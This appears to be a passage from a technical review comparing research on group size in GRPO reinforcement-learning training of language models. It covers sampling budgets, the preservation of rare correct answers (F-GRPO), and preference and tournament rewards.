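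The best group size varied between datasets and over the course of training, so Gong and colleagues estimate $c_1$ and $c_3$ from a small extra sample at the start, at step 25, and every 50 steps from step 50. Policies trained with adjustable group sizes consistently did better than those trained with fixed sizes, with a modest increase in training time. However, a more accurate update is useful only if it leads to a better policy, and the formula leaves out any effect of $G$ on the variety of answers.

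### Experiments with 2 to 2,048 responses

Wu and colleagues make the strongest case for very small groups. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, making ten passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Across five mathematics benchmarks, training with groups of two achieved 98.1% of the performance of training with groups of 16, using 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time.

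The 98.1% figure includes accuracy the models already had before training. Average single-answer accuracy was 22.4% before training, 38.3% with groups of two and 39.4% with groups of 16. Groups of two therefore achieved about 94% of the improvement that groups of 16 did, which is still a good result for an eighth of the sampling. In a longer run on one dataset, groups of two with replacement of silent groups overtook groups of 16 in less time.

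Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, argue for hundreds of responses. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates with groups of 16, and continued training with groups of either 16 or 512:

| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| Groups of 16 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
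| Groups of 512 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| Groups of 512 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The larger groups had two practical advantages. Before silent groups were filtered out, 62% of the larger groups' samples were useful, compared with 41% for groups of 16. Generating many responses to the same prompt also used the hardware better and almost doubled the number of samples per second.

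The gains were small, though, averaging 0.33 percentage points of accuracy over more than 10,000 test results at about 140 hours. Each update with groups of 512 also used eight times as many responses (65,536 against 8,192), so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of batch size. Prompt reweighting probably had little effect, because Liu and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group.

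Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested far more sizes, from 8 to 2,048, in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on two sets of mathematics problems. The starting model solved the easy problems 30–60% of the time and the hard ones at most about 6%.

The best group size rose with the total number of responses the developer could generate, then levelled off. Models trained with small groups improved quickly and then stalled, while those trained with larger groups kept improving for longer. On the easy problems, 512 remained the best size at the largest budgets, even compared with 2,048. On the hard problems, the best size levelled off earlier and at a smaller value.

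On the easy problem set, large groups made the policy more reliable at giving answers it could already find. They also helped on the hard set, where they included rare successes and increased the number of problems the policy could solve at all.

These runs kept the number of prompts per update at 32, so larger groups again meant larger batches. In a separate analysis with the batch size fixed, the best strategy still shifted from using more prompts to sampling more responses per prompt as the budget grew. This makes it less likely that batch size alone explains the trend.

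Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Groups of 32 gave the best results for a given number of training problems, but the best size for a given computation budget grew with the budget. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), models learned more from each grade-school mathematics problem with groups of 64 than with groups of five, but early on they learned more from the same amount of computation with groups of five. Both sizes eventually led to similar peak performance.

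### Why the results differ

The stopping point explains part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues gave both group sizes ten passes through the problems, so groups of two stopped after an eighth as much sampling as the larger groups. That tests whether small groups perform well for the amount of sampling in a short run, and in the budget experiments they often did. Whether small groups eventually catch up is less clear. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that they did, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that they levelled off at lower rewards.

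The effect of group size also depends on how difficult the problems are for the model. Before training, the models that Wu and colleagues used solved 32% to 65% of the problems on MATH-500, one of their benchmarks. Small groups often contain both right and wrong answers at success rates like these. The model in *BroRL* had already trained for thousands of updates, so it probably solved many of its prompts almost always or almost never.

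Wu and colleagues argue that groups of two needn't miss rare successes, because eight visits to a prompt with two attempts each give as many chances as one visit with 16. This is true when the sampling budgets are equal, but in their main experiment groups of two got only 20 attempts per problem, while groups of 16 got 160. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one correct answer is 18% with 20 attempts and 80% with 160.

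Batch size may also explain some of the steadier training that developers see with larger groups. Lian compared groups of two, four and eight on the arithmetic game. Larger groups gave smoother curves, smaller KL divergence from the reference model and higher accuracy, although going from four to eight helped only slightly. Groups of two did poorly in DAPO without a KL penalty. But larger groups also meant more responses per update, which would steady training even with small groups. Wu and colleagues instead used 512 responses in every update, with 256 prompts for groups of two and 32 for groups of 16. They also raised the learning rate eightfold for groups of two, because these runs made fewer updates.

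Evidence from outside language models is of little help here. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller groups did better in classic control tasks such as balancing a pole. Those groups could mix unrelated episodes, whereas a language model's group contains answers to the same prompt.

The conflict is also smaller than it first appears. In *It Takes Two*, groups of 16 beat groups of two by about one point of average accuracy. In *BroRL*, groups of 512 beat groups of 16 by 0.8 points on mathematics after similar training times. Both results are consistent with larger groups bringing small improvements but requiring much more sampling.

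### Rare correct answers

Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show whether the policy has lost unusual ways of solving a problem. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, examine how a group can give a signal without containing a rare correct answer. If $\mu$ is the chance that a response is correct and $\tau$ is the chance that it is the rare correct kind, this happens with probability

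$$(1-\tau)^G - (\mu-\tau)^G - (1-\mu)^G$$

Small groups often provide no training signal, so they leave the policy unchanged. Very large groups usually contain the rare answer. Groups of intermediate size often reinforce the common answers without including the rare one.

The table's second column applies the formula to a prompt that the policy solves half the time, with a rare solution that appears in 2% of responses. The other columns show results for Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO training, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

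| Group size | Gives a signal but misses the rare solution | Accuracy with one attempt | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 48% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 81% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 84% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Single-attempt accuracy rose steadily with group size, but success within 256 attempts was lowest for groups of eight, a very common size. The close match with the formula is partly luck, because the peak moves to larger groups for harder prompts.

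A rare answer stays in the policy even if one group doesn't contain it. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average push on the answer is the same at every group size, because the push is strong when the answer does appear. But several updates in a row can miss the answer by chance and make it less likely, so later groups are even less likely to contain it, much as in genetic drift in a population.

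Plyusov and colleagues suggest that groups of two preserve more because the policy changes slowly. That can't be the whole explanation, since groups of two improved single-attempt performance by 25 points, compared with 28 for groups of 32.

Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies the advantages in each group by

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{G}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a group with seven correct answers out of eight gets a weight of 0.35, and a group with one correct answer gets 0.94. This weakens the reinforcement of answers the policy already gives often. With groups of eight, the weighting raised success within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, matching the result for groups of 32. This success rate improved for all nine combinations of three models and three training methods. An AI judge also found a wider range of mathematical strategies in the answers.

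Smaller updates may explain much of F-GRPO's gain. When Plyusov and colleagues kept ordinary GRPO with groups of eight and lowered the learning rate by about a third, success within 256 attempts rose 5.1 points to 69.2%. F-GRPO raised it by 6.2 points and had slightly better single-attempt accuracy.

A drop in success over many attempts doesn't always mean that the policy has lost alternative solutions. It also appeared in a maze experiment where each maze had only one accepted route, so there were no alternatives to lose. The policy must have become less able to find the route in some mazes.

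### Rewards from preferences and tournaments

None of these experiments varies the group size with preference rewards, but the GRPO formula implies some of the effects. A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so almost every group provides a training signal. In a group of two, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, whether their scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. The advantages therefore depend only on the order of the scores, as selection does in best-of-n. In larger groups, they also depend on the relative gaps between scores.

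Larger groups could be more vulnerable to a reward model's mistakes. If one response scores far above the rest and the rest are tied, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1 for groups of two and 3.9 for groups of 16. A rare, badly overrated response would therefore get a stronger push in a larger group. This follows from the formula, but whether it speeds up overoptimization in practice is an open question.

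Tournament rewards avoid such extreme values. *ArenaRL* (2026) describes a round-robin in which every response is compared with every other, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Because large groups require many comparisons, *ArenaRL* uses the round-robin as a standard for judging tournament formats that need fewer.

If the judge ranks responses consistently and without ties, the rewards in a group of a given size always have the same mean and standard deviation. A response at quantile $F$ of the policy's output wins a share $F$ of its comparisons on average, so its expected advantage is proportional to $F - 0.5$ at every group size $G$. For this kind of reward, a larger group therefore only reduces noise, apart from a change of scale that the learning rate can offset. However, prompts whose responses are almost equally good get the same spread of rewards as prompts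 whose responses differ greatly in quality, so much of the training may go to trivial distinctions.

Tournament rewards also make progress harder to track, because the average share of wins in a round-robin is always one half, however good the responses become. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long documents, therefore uses separate tests to measure improvement. It found that contests between two responses and among larger sets could both work well, with different numbers of repeated contests. That comparison is about the list length $K$, so it doesn't establish how many responses to sample for each prompt.
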